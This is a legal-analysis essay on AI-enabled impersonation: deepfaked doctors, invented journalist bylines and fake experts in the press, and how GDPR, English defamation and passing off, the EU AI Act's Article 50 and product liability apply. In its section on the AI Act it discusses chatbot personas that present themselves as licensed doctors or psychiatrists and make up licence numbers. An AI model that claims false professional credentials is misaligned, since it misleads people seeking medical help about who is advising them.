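Data protection law offers a way around the hosting exemption. In 2018 an unidentified person placed an advert on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia, falsely stating that a woman offered sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. Removal within an hour would very likely have been quick enough to keep the hosting exemption under the ordinary rules.

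The woman relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In December 2025 the EU's highest court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advert, meaning it shared responsibility for how the data was used. The law firm Reed Smith explains that the marketplace set the parameters of publication and pursued its own purposes. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), a marketplace must identify adverts that contain sensitive data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advert unless the person described has explicitly consented or another exception applies. It must also try to prevent such adverts from being copied, and it cannot avoid these duties by claiming the hosting exemption.

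The ruling would help some impersonated doctors more than others, because the duty to check identities depends on "sensitive" data, such as information about a person's health, sex life or religion. The fake Taylor-Robinson talked about other people's menopause, not his own health, so the duty probably would not apply. It would be much more likely to apply to a fake in which a doctor describes her own cancer and the supplement that supposedly cured it. The information does not have to be true, since the claim about the Romanian woman was also false.

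LexBlog also urges caution in applying the ruling beyond its facts, which involved a marketplace advert and a severe breach of privacy. A video in a social media feed is a somewhat different case. A platform that counts as a controller would still have general duties under the GDPR, including accuracy, and a doctor could rely on these to bring a claim over a video that shows their face but reveals no sensitive data.

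Poland's data protection authority (UODO) banned Meta from showing adverts in the country that misused the data of Omenaa Mensah and Rafał Brzoska, two public figures. An administrative court refused to suspend the bans while Meta challenged them, according to UODO's *WSA refused to suspend the enforcement of the decisions*. The pair also sued, and a Warsaw appeals court kept an interim injunction for Mensah but lifted Brzoska's because it was too broad, according to XYZ's *A Warsaw judgment with global implications for Meta's advertising model*.

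### Whether platforms can check every speaker

Platforms object that they cannot verify the identity of everyone who appears in a video. According to Linklaters, a platform that is responsible for users' posts will likely have to choose between aggressive automated removal and serious legal risk. Orrick warns in *Are Operators of Online Marketplaces Responsible for User Content Under the GDPR?* (2025) that the Russmedia ruling may require burdensome monitoring. In the EFF's *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026), Christoph Schmon argues that every major platform ranks its users' posts and that ranking alone should not count as control.

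The objection is persuasive for ordinary posts that nobody has reported. Taylor-Robinson's real conference talk and the fake one share a room, face and slides, so an automatic filter that caught the fake might well remove the original. It might also catch a satirist or a journalist explaining the scam. A platform that had to verify every speaker's identity would shut out many people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

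The objection is much weaker for paid adverts, because the platform has a paying customer whom it can ask for identification. Baneke and colleagues cite internal documents, obtained by Reuters, showing that Meta removed a suspected scam advert only when its system put the probability of fraud at 95% or higher. Meta therefore kept showing many adverts that it already had doubts about. TikTok could also have acted on a fake video of Taylor-Robinson without checking every speaker in advance, because his university had told it that the video was fake and a moderator could have confirmed this with a phone call.

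### What the copied doctor can claim

English law has no general right of publicity, so a British doctor has to use older claims such as defamation. Defamation usually involves a false statement about the claimant. A deepfake makes the claimant appear to say something himself, and the damaging falsehood is the suggestion that he really said it. Defamation can cover this kind of false suggestion. In 1931 the House of Lords accepted that a chocolate advertisement could defame the amateur golfer Cyril Tolley, because it implied that he had taken money for his endorsement. A viewer might likewise think that Taylor-Robinson had sold the use of his professional name to a supplements company.

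For statements published since the start of 2014, an English claimant must also show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to his reputation. This is hard to show because the people the video fooled may have thought well of him. One commented, "Exactly what I'm going through". His best evidence would come from colleagues, patients' parents or research funders who believed he had made the video and thought less of him for it. He would also normally have to sue within a year.

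A label could defeat a defamation claim. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected a case by two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours*. A newspaper had printed pictures of their faces on other people's bodies in pornographic poses, but its article made clear that the pictures were fake. YouTube told Full Fact that it had labelled the videos on one account as "altered or synthetic content". Such a label helps protect the copied doctor's reputation and so weakens his claim, but it should only do so if viewers notice it.

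The maker's anonymity helps the claimant in one respect. A website in England normally has a defence to defamation if it did not post the statement itself. But if the claimant cannot identify the poster and sends the website a formal notice, the website must follow a fixed procedure to keep that defence. Under that procedure, the website removes the statement in about nine days if the poster does not reply. Few people in Taylor-Robinson's position would know to send that notice instead of pressing the report button.

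Passing off, the English claim against trading on someone else's goodwill, fits false endorsements better. The claimant must show that he has goodwill, that the defendant misled the public into connecting him with the product, and that this damaged him. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002 after a radio station altered a photograph of him holding a mobile phone so that he appeared to be holding a radio. An appeals court later set his damages at £25,000, based on what he would have charged for an endorsement. A television doctor whose name has commercial value could bring a similar claim. A university professor who has never endorsed anything would find it harder to prove goodwill or the fee he would have charged.

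Some of these options are unavailable if the doctor has died, because defamation and data protection law protect only living people. Michael Mosley, a British television doctor, died in 2024, and the following year fake videos of him promoted Wellness Nest products. His family would have to rely on whatever business goodwill survived him.

### What the misled patient can claim

A woman who bought the probiotic because of the "thermometer leg" video can ask the seller for a refund. But she would have to link the affiliate's false statement to the company, and few people would go to court over the price of a bottle of pills.

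The more serious injury would come from a viewer giving up a treatment that worked. Sean Mackey, a Stanford pain specialist whom scammers also copied, told Full Fact that this was the real danger. The patient could not sue Mackey or Taylor-Robinson, since neither gave her any advice. She could sue the video's maker for deceit if she could find him. The seller could argue that its product was harmless and that it never told her to stop her medicine. She might also struggle to prove that the video caused her decision, because watching a video leaves less evidence than asking a chatbot for advice. Her viewing history might show that she saw it, and a message to a friend might show that she believed it.

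Her claim against the platform may depend on when she saw the video. If she saw it before anyone reported it, she would face the hosting exemption. If she saw it in September, after the university's complaint, she could argue that TikTok already knew about it. Either way, she would also have to persuade a court that a platform owes its users a duty of care over false health advice, which is far from settled in English law. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets users seek compensation when a platform's breach of its duties harms them.

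### Damage that no court can repair

A successful claim could bring a doctor money and an order to remove the video, but it could not identify most of the people behind the 365,000 views or tell them that he never said any of it. TikTok's ban removed the video and its comments together, which gave people who had believed it no sign that it was fake. One of Taylor-Robinson's friends told him that the friend's own wife had almost believed the video until their daughter pointed out that it was fake, and strangers would have had less reason to doubt it.

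Doctors who cannot afford a lawsuit can sometimes complain through a platform's appeals system, but this is also slow. In June 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, took up Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), about a fake video that showed a real volunteer as a newly appointed health official giving advice. In September the board ordered the video removed and made nine recommendations, according to Constantin's *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate* (2026). The decision came three months after the board accepted the case, about twice as long as Taylor-Robinson waited for TikTok.

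## Journalists who did not exist: invented bylines and the publishers who ran them

In 2025, at least six publications in Britain and the United States found that they had run articles by a freelance journalist called Margaux Blanchard, who does not seem to exist. Whoever wrote to their editors has never come forward. David Taylor-Robinson could complain that someone had copied his face, but when a byline is invented, there is no real person whose identity was copied. Journalists also need no licence, so there is no licensing board to complain to.

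### How the Blanchard articles came to light

Wired, the American technology magazine, published a Blanchard article on 7 May 2025 about couples who had married in online games such as Minecraft. The editing went smoothly, but according to Tobitt, in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, problems arose when Wired tried to pay her. She could not supply the details its payments system required and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the article through two AI-detection tools, and both classified it as likely human-written. The staff concluded that it was an AI fabrication only after checking its details. One of the people it quoted, a Chicago wedding officiant, does not appear to exist.

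Wired took the article down about two weeks after publication, but told readers only that the piece did not meet its editorial standards. That gave other editors no reason to distrust the byline, and Blanchard kept pitching. In early August she offered Jacob Furedi, who runs the reportage magazine Dispatch, a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained in secret on human remains. Furedi could not find the town. She replied that Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself" and that she had pieced the story together partly from public records requests. He asked to see the requests, got no answer on that point, and alerted Press Gazette, a British trade magazine for journalists.

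Tobitt (2025), in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*, traced the byline to six outlets. Business Insider ran two first-person essays in April and removed them two and a half hours after Press Gazette raised its doubts. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for free expression, admitted that its piece about journalists in Guatemala appeared to be the work of AI. Naked Politics, a British site for young people, withdrew an article on mental health services because it could not trace the experts quoted. SFGate and Cone Magazine also removed theirs. Wired made the fullest admission, saying its story had received neither a proper fact-check nor a final edit from a senior editor, both of which a first-time contributor should generally get.

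Business Insider then searched its archive. On 2 September 2025 it removed 38 more essays published under other names, along with 19 author pages, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Wired Retracts Article By 'AI Freelancer'*. Some of the authors had contradicted themselves. The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe* reports that "Nate Giovanni" claimed to have two daughters and a small son in December, and two sons and a newborn the following March.

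It is unclear how much of this writing AI produced. Business Insider said it had not determined whether anyone used AI for the essays, and the Daily Beast's detection software did not identify them as machine-written. The nonexistent town and untraceable sources are better evidence of fabrication than a detector's score, though a person could have invented them without AI. AI mainly makes such fabrication easier, since one person can produce articles under several invented bylines at once.

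### The reviewers at Sports Illustrated

The origin of the best-known earlier case was easier to trace. On 27 November 2023 the news site Futurism reported that Sports Illustrated had run articles by authors who could not be found anywhere else online. Their portraits were for sale on websites offering AI-generated headshots. KTVZ's *Sports Illustrated deletes articles published under fake author names* recounts that, while Futurism was still reporting, some of the authors disappeared from the magazine's site and their articles reappeared under other names that also seemed fictitious.

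The Arena Group, which published *Sports Illustrated*, blamed a contractor, AdVon Commerce. In the statement reproduced in Gizmodo's *Sports Illustrated Allegedly Dupes Readers With Fake AI-Created Writers*, Arena said the articles were product reviews licensed from AdVon, which had assured it that humans wrote them all. Arena said "a number of" AdVon's articles had run on its websites but gave no total. It admitted that AdVon had given some writers pen names to protect their privacy, and said it did not condone the practice. Arena removed the articles and ended the partnership. Futurism replied that its own sources disputed AdVon's assurance and that Arena had not explained the AI-generated faces.

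Pen names are an old and often respectable practice, but they don't normally come with a purchased headshot and an invented biography. Santa Clara University published an ethics analysis arguing that the real problem was presenting the reviews as the work of legitimate human reviewers. That seems right, and the misrepresentation matters more for a product review than for most articles, because readers rely on someone having tried the product.

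Other publishers have made up writers without a contractor's help. In June 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT found that Ventures Media, which publishes Elle and Marie Claire in Belgium, was crediting articles to invented journalists with AI-generated portraits (Tobitt, *AI in journalism*, 2026). Two of these bylines appeared on more than half of the articles on Elle Belgium. The company called it a test, and an executive said that the articles "have not been editorially reviewed", but the label later added to them says that the editorial team reviewed and edited them. The contradiction could cost the company money, because the EU AI Act exempts AI-written text from its labelling duty only if the text has had human review and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

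A larger case followed in September 2026. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought established news sites and filled them with AI articles under invented names. The brothers say their sites get 50 million page views a month. Justin Brown, one of the brothers, admitted that until May 2026 the bylines "did not identify real people" and that some of the biographies contained false credentials. Unlike Wired, which was fooled by a stranger, Brown Brothers Media knew its bylines were invented.

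### Experts nobody could find

An invented person can also appear in an article as a source. Companies send newspapers ready-made advice from a gardener, travel writer or psychologist, hoping for a link to their website, because links from newspapers raise a site's position in search results. In January 2026, *Named* (Waugh, 2026) listed more than 50 apparently fake experts who had featured over 1,000 times in the British press. One was Barbara Santini, supposedly a psychiatrist working for a sex-toy retailer, who had appeared dozens of times.

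For *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026), Press Gazette checked 250 articles quoting experts, 50 each from The Sun, the Daily Express, the Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star. In 24 of them, nearly one in ten, the expert did not exist, could not be traced or had no name. The rate for the whole press is probably lower, because the magazine picked those five titles after catching them doing this before. It also removed a dating company's relationship expert from its list after the company stood by her experience.

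The practice has continued since it was exposed. In September 2026, Press Gazette reported that outlets including Forbes, Vice and Glamour had quoted "Dr Eleni Nicolaou", supposedly an art therapist, more than 30 times in the preceding months. She was the resident expert of a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with sources, removed her profile after her details proved false.

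These companies are much easier to find than Margaux Blanchard because they invent experts to get links to their businesses, and those links identify them. One travel company, Global Work and Travel, told Press Gazette that its travel writer Jessie Chambers was "an editorial byline and representative voice", meaning that she was not a real person.

### Who could answer in court

The person behind Blanchard is the obvious defendant. Fraud generally requires a knowingly false statement that persuades someone to act and causes a loss. Blanchard offered editors interviews that apparently never took place, and the editors commissioned the articles. An invented interview would also break the usual contract between a publisher and a freelance. In 2025 the editor of the Scottish Law Society's journal withdrew an article by Victoria Goldiee, another freelance, because he believed its quotations were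 fabricated. He cited a breach of her "contractual obligations" and apologised, but did not announce any claim.

The small sums involved explain most of this restraint. Naked Politics paid Blanchard £75. Business Insider pays $200 to $300 for a personal essay, so the 40 essays it deleted would have cost at most $12,000, and several people may have shared the money. A publisher would first have to pay to find out who the writer was and where she lived. Wired, which suffered the most embarrassment, may have paid Blanchard nothing because its payments system had stopped her.

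In September 2026, Science magazine withdrew an article after finding that the author had posed as Caroline Williams, an established British freelance. It is seeking the return of the £1,000 fee, and is the only publisher in these cases known to be trying to recover its money. It has a better chance than most because it knows where it sent the payment, though the person who collected it may have used another false name.

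A publisher is responsible for what it prints, whoever wrote it, and its main legal risk is defamation. A newspaper that prints a false accusation by a nonexistent reporter cannot shift the blame to her. If its apology admits that nobody checked the story, the plaintiff could use that admission as good evidence of negligence. In the United States, Section 230 might protect a website such as Daily Kos, where members post articles that staff do not review. A magazine that commissioned, edited and paid for an article would find it much harder to invoke.

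The Blanchard articles created little of this liability because they were mostly about invented people, such as a wedding officiant, who have no reputations to damage. The OECD's AI incident monitor classified one report of the affair as background information, not an incident, because the report described no injury or violation of rights (*Major Publications Retract AI-Generated Articles by Fake Journalist*, 2025). A real person falsely accused of a crime in an article would be in a very different position. So would the real people Goldiee quoted who denied having spoken to her, if the quotes had damaged them.

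Readers have a stronger case when the false name helped sell something. A review by someone who never existed, and so never tried the product, fits the Federal Trade Commission's test for deception fairly well. Arena and AdVon were both plausible targets, but neither appears to have faced a government case or a consumer lawsuit over the reviews. Arena could also have sued AdVon if their agreement promised human authors, but the only remedy it announced was ending the relationship.

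Investors could lose far more than shoppers. Waugh (2026), in *Tech websites remove articles after failing to verify journalists exist*, examined four finance writers whose identities Press Gazette could not confirm, after it had questioned four others earlier. Several of the newer four had promoted cryptocurrencies linked to a public relations agency, including Gladius, which collapsed and cost investors money. An investor who bought because of such an article would have a loss to claim, but would need to show who was behind the byline. Rijo (2026), in *Press Gazette finds four more crypto writers it cannot verify exist*, reports that two agencies have denied employing the writers.

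The model provider faces almost no legal risk. No publisher has established which model, if any, wrote the Blanchard articles, and drafting a feature about online weddings is an ordinary use of a chatbot. Providers sometimes have evidence that publishers lack. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts originating in Iran whose users had worked on almost 100 articles under seven invented bylines, placed in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI could see what the users had typed, while the publisher of a small Florida newspaper had seen only an email from a think tank he trusted. OpenAI thought a commercial firm was probably running the campaign for hire, but could not identify it. No court had ordered OpenAI to ban the accounts, and banning them did not compensate the newspapers.

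### Who paid for the exposure

Almost nobody has been taken to court, so the penalty has been embarrassment, which scarcely affects the person who invented the writer. Blanchard's name is now useless, but whoever invented it can easily make up another. Publishers suffer more, though large ones recover quickly. A company source told the Daily Beast that Business Insider publishes around 70,000 articles a year. The 40 essays it deleted equal less than 0.1% of that.

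Brown Brothers Media is the exception, perhaps because its whole business depended on traffic. Google had apparently begun to suppress its sites before Futurism's article appeared, and the company reportedly stopped publishing afterwards. A search engine can therefore punish a publisher more severely than any of the courts or regulators in these cases, and without giving reasons. The writers the company had laid off gained nothing from Google's action.

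Small newsrooms and individual editors have been the most candid about running invented bylines. In April 2026, Mississippi Free Press published an opinion column by an author who turned out to be invented, and its opinion editor, Kevin Edwards, told readers that "the mistake was mine". Sports Illustrated's staff were embarrassed by something they had not done, and their union said it deplored being associated with a practice so disrespectful to readers.

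Press regulators have done little. Naked Politics consulted Impress, the British regulator it belongs to, and cited its standards when it removed Blanchard's article. No published ruling on the case, or on any invented byline or expert in the British press, had come to light by early December 2026. These regulators respond to complaints about publications that have chosen to join them, and readers who don't know that an expert is invented won't complain. Public relations trade bodies can likewise discipline only their members. The two main British ones have urged journalists to check their member registers, but Waugh (2026), in *PR bodies launch campaign against fake experts after Press Gazette investigation*, notes that many of the suspect agencies seem not to exist either.

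Honest freelance journalists may have lost the most. Edwards called it unfortunate that he must now treat new writers with suspicion, and he pulled three planned columns because he noticed similar signs. Caroline Williams discovered that her impostor had approached at least six publications in a few months. She pointed out that an editor who had a bad experience with the impostor would understandably refuse a pitch from her.

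### What it costs to check a writer

The new checks are mostly meant to confirm that a writer is a real person. Science's editors will now speak to contributors by phone and video, although its managing news editor conceded that this is "probably not a perfect system either". The Ottawa Citizen went further after running three opinion pieces by "Daniel Robson". He claimed that dental surgery prevented him from talking, and he stopped corresponding when the paper asked to meet him. The paper now considers opinion pitches only from people who live in Ottawa or are often there, and they must meet a staff journalist and pose for a photograph.

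A face-to-face meeting would have stopped Robson, but it would also exclude an honest writer who lives far away or cannot safely let a newspaper photograph her. The Mississippi Free Press is recruiting through local networks, which will favour people its editors already know. Reach, which publishes the Mirror and the Express, has drawn up a directory of trusted public relations agencies and may block all email from the worst offenders. A new agency with real clients will find it harder to get journalists' attention.

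Plagiarism Today's *Mississippi Publication Accidentally Publishes AI Article* (2026) describes identity checks as tedious work that editors have neither the training nor the time to do. Relying on other publications instead has failed badly. Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, accepted an article from Robson because other outlets had already published him. Its editor called this "a form of trust cascade in which publication itself becomes a credential". One editor whom Blanchard pitched early on admitted he might have believed her if he had seen her later bylines.

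Proof of identity also does not show that a story is true. The Toronto editor who investigated Victoria Goldiee spoke to a real person by telephone and still believed she was lying to him. To check the story, an editor has to contact the people quoted. Sophia Epstein, a former magazine editor, began asking writers for identification from their interviewees. This would have exposed Blanchard quickly, but it adds unpaid work for honest writers, who must line up real sources before being hired and compete with people who can invent them in seconds. Everything Is Horrible's *Journalists Have Been Turning Into AI Slop For Years*, by a freelance who writes seven or eight articles a week, argues that low pay already gives an advantage to anyone willing to use ChatGPT and lie.

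The easiest check that worked was looking at how writers asked to be paid. Wired became suspicious over Blanchard's payment details, and the Mississippi Free Press over an invoice in a different name. Both had already published by then. Asking for the same details before publication would have saved them a retraction with little effort. This check would not have caught Robson, because the Ottawa Citizen did not pay for his articles.

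## The EU AI Act's disclosure duties and what they leave uncovered

When Elle Belgium credited articles to invented journalists in 2025, no EU rule specifically required it to tell readers that AI had written them. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has required such a notice in some cases. It also applies to chatbots and to AI-made images, audio and video. Article 50 requires companies to disclose only the use of AI, and does not require an AI persona's claims about itself to be true.

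Two longer documents explain how to comply. Six independent experts drafted the first, a voluntary code on marking and labelling AI content published on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have accepted the code as adequate, so signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance. The second document, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dates from 20 July and is more useful on personas. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

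### Who has to disclose

Under the Act, a "provider" is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. For Dr Lee, the invented cardiologist, the provider is the website, which built a chat service around another company's model. The company that trained the model is a provider only of systems it offers itself, such as its own chatbot. Article 50 does not explicitly apply to models, and the European Commission only encourages their makers to build in disclosure. The website therefore has a duty to disclose, but the model's maker, the kind of supplier Garcia's lawyers worked hard to reach, has none for this persona.

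The Act defines a "deployer" as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. The man who wrote Dr Lee for fun is therefore not a deployer. He would probably become one if he regularly earned money from his characters, since the European Commission treats any activity that brings a regular economic benefit as professional. Even then, writing a text character would not trigger the deployer's labelling duties, which concern deep fakes and certain published text.

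A platform that only carries other people's AI content is neither a provider nor a deployer. The Commission encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels, but their legal duties come from other laws, such as the EU's hosting rules.

### A chatbot that says it is a doctor

Article 50(1) requires the website to design its service so that the woman who consults Dr Lee is told she is talking to an AI system. Under Article 50(5), it must tell her clearly, no later than the start of the conversation. The only exception relevant to Dr Lee applies when it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person that they are talking to an AI.

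The European Commission would limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left". Most people know that chatbots exist but may not recognise one when they meet it. A human profile picture makes the AI less obvious. A service open to the general public cannot normally rely on the exception, because its visitors will include children and other people who are easily misled. The Commission's examples of obvious AI are mostly workplace tools, such as a diagnostic assistant available only to trained health professionals.

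Another of its examples is a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. That example applies only if all users, including vulnerable ones, can tell that no other human is taking part. A role-play site might claim that Emilie, the chatbot psychiatrist in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, is similar to a game character, but it is doubtful that people who find Emilie while looking for real help can tell that no human is involved.

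The Commission considers a line in the terms and conditions insufficient notice on its own, and it also rejects vague labels such as "assistant" and general statements that a website uses AI. One prominent notice is enough for most services, but health advice, legal help and AI companions are likely to need periodic reminders. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever a user asks or seems confused about this.

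Character.AI's standing warning that a character is not a real person might satisfy part of this duty, if it also states that the character is an AI. If a user in Lyon asked Emilie, "Are you human?", the service would have to make the character say that it is an AI. The Pennsylvania investigator instead asked whether Emilie held a licence. A careful provider would treat that question as a sign of confusion and repeat the notice, but Article 50 would not stop the chatbot from adding an invented licence number in the next sentence. The guidelines do not cover professional titles.

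Telling users that they are talking to a machine could make its false medical licence easier for some of them to believe. Some may dismiss the licence as nonsense, but others may conclude that a medical regulator has approved the software, which is understandable given Utah's partnership with Doctronic, the self-described AI doctor.

### Marks that only software can read

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form software can read, and to make sure people can detect it. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, notes that this was the only part of Article 50 the EU postponed in its June 2026 amendments. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now applies to both old and new systems.

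Companies that sign the code will generally mark images, audio and video that they expect to circulate online with both signed metadata, which is stored with the file, and a watermark, which is a pattern in the content that people cannot perceive. Text in a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so only the watermark is possible. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a comparison of the Act, the guidelines and the code, reports that the code treats text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) as too short to watermark. Dr Lee's reassurance about the two-week break would fall well below that limit and carry no mark. For longer chat text, providers may for now restrict detection tools to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because the results are less reliable.

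Watermarks should be more useful against fake videos. TikTok took more than six weeks to ban the account that impersonated David Taylor-Robinson, a Liverpool professor. If the videos had contained a watermark, his university could have sent TikTok a detector's result with its first complaint, and the moderator would have had little to judge.

A mark would not have told him who made the videos. According to the Commission, the duty concerns how content was created, not who created it, and providers should not process information about the creator to meet it. That protects satirists and whistleblowers as well as fraudsters. The maker could also choose a tool whose developer ignores the law, or try to strip the marks. Signatories to the code are expected to make their marks robust, but the Act requires this only as far as technically feasible.

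### A copied doctor and an invented one

Article 50(4) requires a deployer who makes a deep fake to disclose that AI generated or altered it. The label has to be visible or audible without special tools, so a hidden mark is not enough. Signatories to the code can use an official icon with the words "AI generated" or "AI modified". For a video, they must show a label at the beginning, after interruptions and at regular intervals.

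The fake videos of Taylor-Robinson easily meet the Act's definition of a deep fake, because they showed a real person and viewers took them for authentic. The labelling duty does not cover them, however, since deployers need not label deep fakes made before 2 August 2026. If the account's owner made a new one today and earned commissions from it, he would have to label it, even if he lived outside the EU. The European Commission counts posting a deep fake on the globally accessible internet as directing it at people in the Union.

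The supplements company would probably not share that duty. A business that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI is not a deployer, and it has even less control over an affiliate who makes videos unasked. The duty to add the label therefore falls on the anonymous video maker, who is unlikely to comply because he earns his money from viewers believing the doctor is real. The duty is more useful against companies that a fine or scandal would seriously hurt.

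Someone with no commercial motive may have no duty to disclose a deep fake. The Commission's examples of exempt personal use include people who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media. An opponent of vaccines who copied a paediatrician's face out of conviction, and earned nothing from it, would probably be exempt, so no one would have to tell the parents watching that the video was fake. The company that supplied the software would still have to mark the video, and the paediatrician could still use defamation or data protection law.

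It is less certain that a video of an invented doctor is a deep fake. The Act defines a deep fake as content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic. On an ordinary reading, a face that belongs to nobody does not resemble an existing person. The Commission, however, considers it enough that the person "can plausibly exist", and expressly includes realistic avatars and personas. It excludes only subjects with no potential to mislead, such as flying humans. A talking Dr Lee in a white coat would therefore need a label.

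The Commission's reading fits the purpose of the rule, because viewers of a health video do not usually know the doctor and will trust an invented one as readily as a copied one. The definition also gives this reading some support, because it covers "events", and a faked event is usually one that never happened. A strict reading of "existing" would therefore exclude many of the fakes the rule seems meant to catch.

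A company facing a fine could reasonably argue that legislators chose the word "existing", and that it would add very little if every realistic human counted. Courts are also reluctant to punish people under wording that did not clearly cover their conduct. New York's legislators avoided the problem by writing a separate rule for "synthetic performers" who resemble no identifiable person. I expect the Court of Justice to give considerable weight to the purpose of the rule, but the question is not settled.

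A maker might also call the invented doctor fiction, since evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works need only a discreet disclosure that does not spoil the work under Article 50(4). But the fictional nature must be evident to the audience, and the Commission applies the full labelling duty to videos that both inform and entertain. It gives a realistic synthetic influencer trying out a sponsored product as an example of content that does not qualify, and a synthetic doctor recommending a probiotic is hardly different.

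### An article under an invented byline

A second rule in Article 50(4) covers AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public health, consumer safety and cultural developments that merit debate. One of its examples is a lifestyle article comparing the effects of diets on a disease. A feature about weddings in online games might not qualify. A product description would not qualify unless it made claims about something like health or safety.

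The deployer can leave off the label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text or a responsible editor has controlled it, and if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must include fact-checking. A spelling check, an automated check or a quick approval is not enough, and a substantial AI rewrite after the editor signs off cancels the exemption.

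Neither the rule nor the exemption mentions the author's name. Suppose a magazine has AI write an article about blood pressure, checks every fact with a specialist and publishes it under the name "Dana Lee, health correspondent". The magazine has complied, even though Dana Lee does not exist. If it skips the review, it must disclose that AI wrote the article, but not that the correspondent is invented.

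Many invented journalists have an AI-generated portrait, and the Commission considers a realistic image of a nonexistent person a deep fake if it would appear authentic. The publisher would therefore have to label the portrait even if the article needs no label. Few readers would still believe the author was real after seeing "AI generated" on the portrait, so this may be the rule that affects invented bylines most directly.

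Under the exemption, whoever holds editorial responsibility should also publish their identity and contact details, so someone defamed by an invented reporter would at least know where to write. The publisher may name a function, such as "the editor", instead of an individual.

A publisher deceived by a freelancer is not the deployer, because it did not use an AI system. The freelancer is the deployer if AI wrote the article and the work was professional, and would have to disclose the AI's role to readers through an editor who does not know about it. The Act might cover a more automated version of the scheme, in which an AI agent writes to editors by itself. The agent's provider would then have to design it to identify itself as AI and name the person it acts for. A human who copies a chatbot's replies into his own emails has no duty to the editor under Article 50(1), because the editor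 is corresponding with him and not directly with the machine.

### Fines, but no compensation

National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of other products, enforce most of these duties. The EU's AI Office takes over in some cases, for example when one company provides both the model and the system built on it. Anyone can file a complaint. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

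For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the fixed amount and the percentage of turnover. A content business with a turnover of €2 million risks at most €60,000, and the authority may well set a smaller fine depending on how serious the breach was. That could be less than the business earns from its fake doctors. Ropes & Gray also points out that authorities in different countries may interpret the duties differently, which gives companies another reason to sign the code.

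The victim gets none of this money. Article 50 gives no right to compensation to the woman who stopped her tablets, the doctor whose face appeared in the video or the freelance who lost work to an invented rival. Some national laws might allow a claim based on a breach. In Germany, for example, a person can recover damages from someone who broke a statute intended to protect people like her. It is unsettled whether Article 50 is such a statute, and the claimant would still have to show that the missing notice caused her loss. A website that gave the notice would not be liable on this ground, however bad its advice.

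The European Commission stresses that complying with the disclosure duties does not make a persona lawful. A doctor can still enforce her image rights against a correctly labelled deep fake. Article 5 of the Act separately bans AI systems that use purposefully deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A company that built fake doctors to sell pills might break that ban, but a role-play site whose model makes up a licence number could argue that nobody intended to deceive.

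EU consumer law fits false credentials better than the AI Act does. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to mislead consumers about the traders' own qualifications, and consumers who suffer loss can claim compensation or end the contract under national rules. Like its American equivalents, the directive applies only to commercial conduct.

### Bad advice from a defective product

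The most important change for the woman's medical costs is a new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. As under American product liability law, she would have to prove that a defect caused her injury, but not that the company was careless.

The directive defines software as a product, including AI systems that a company runs remotely, which settles the question Judge Conway considered in Garcia's case. The website would count as the manufacturer of the chat service. If the model were defective, the company that trained it could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. Neither could rely on terms of service that exclude liability for an injury. The directive's introductory recitals add that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective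 product safe, so the one at the bottom of Dr Lee's page would not be a complete defence.

The directive also makes evidence easier to get. Once the woman presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant documents, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. This second ground might give Article 50 some force in a private lawsuit. One stated purpose of the duty to disclose AI is to prevent overreliance, and she could argue that overreliance led to her stroke. The company would answer that a transparency rule is not a safety requirement.

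Old products remain under the 1985 directive, which does not mention software. Under the new directive's recitals, a substantially modified product counts as newly marketed from the date of the modification, so a chatbot launched in 2025 could still come under the new rules. Chatbot companies replace their models so often that many services will probably do so fairly soon.

The greatest uncertainty is whether wrong advice can be a defect. The recitals count software as a product but exclude information. The Court of Justice drew a similar line in 2021 in a case about an Austrian newspaper. Its herbal column had recommended leaving grated horseradish on a painful joint for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the advice rather than the printed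 paper.

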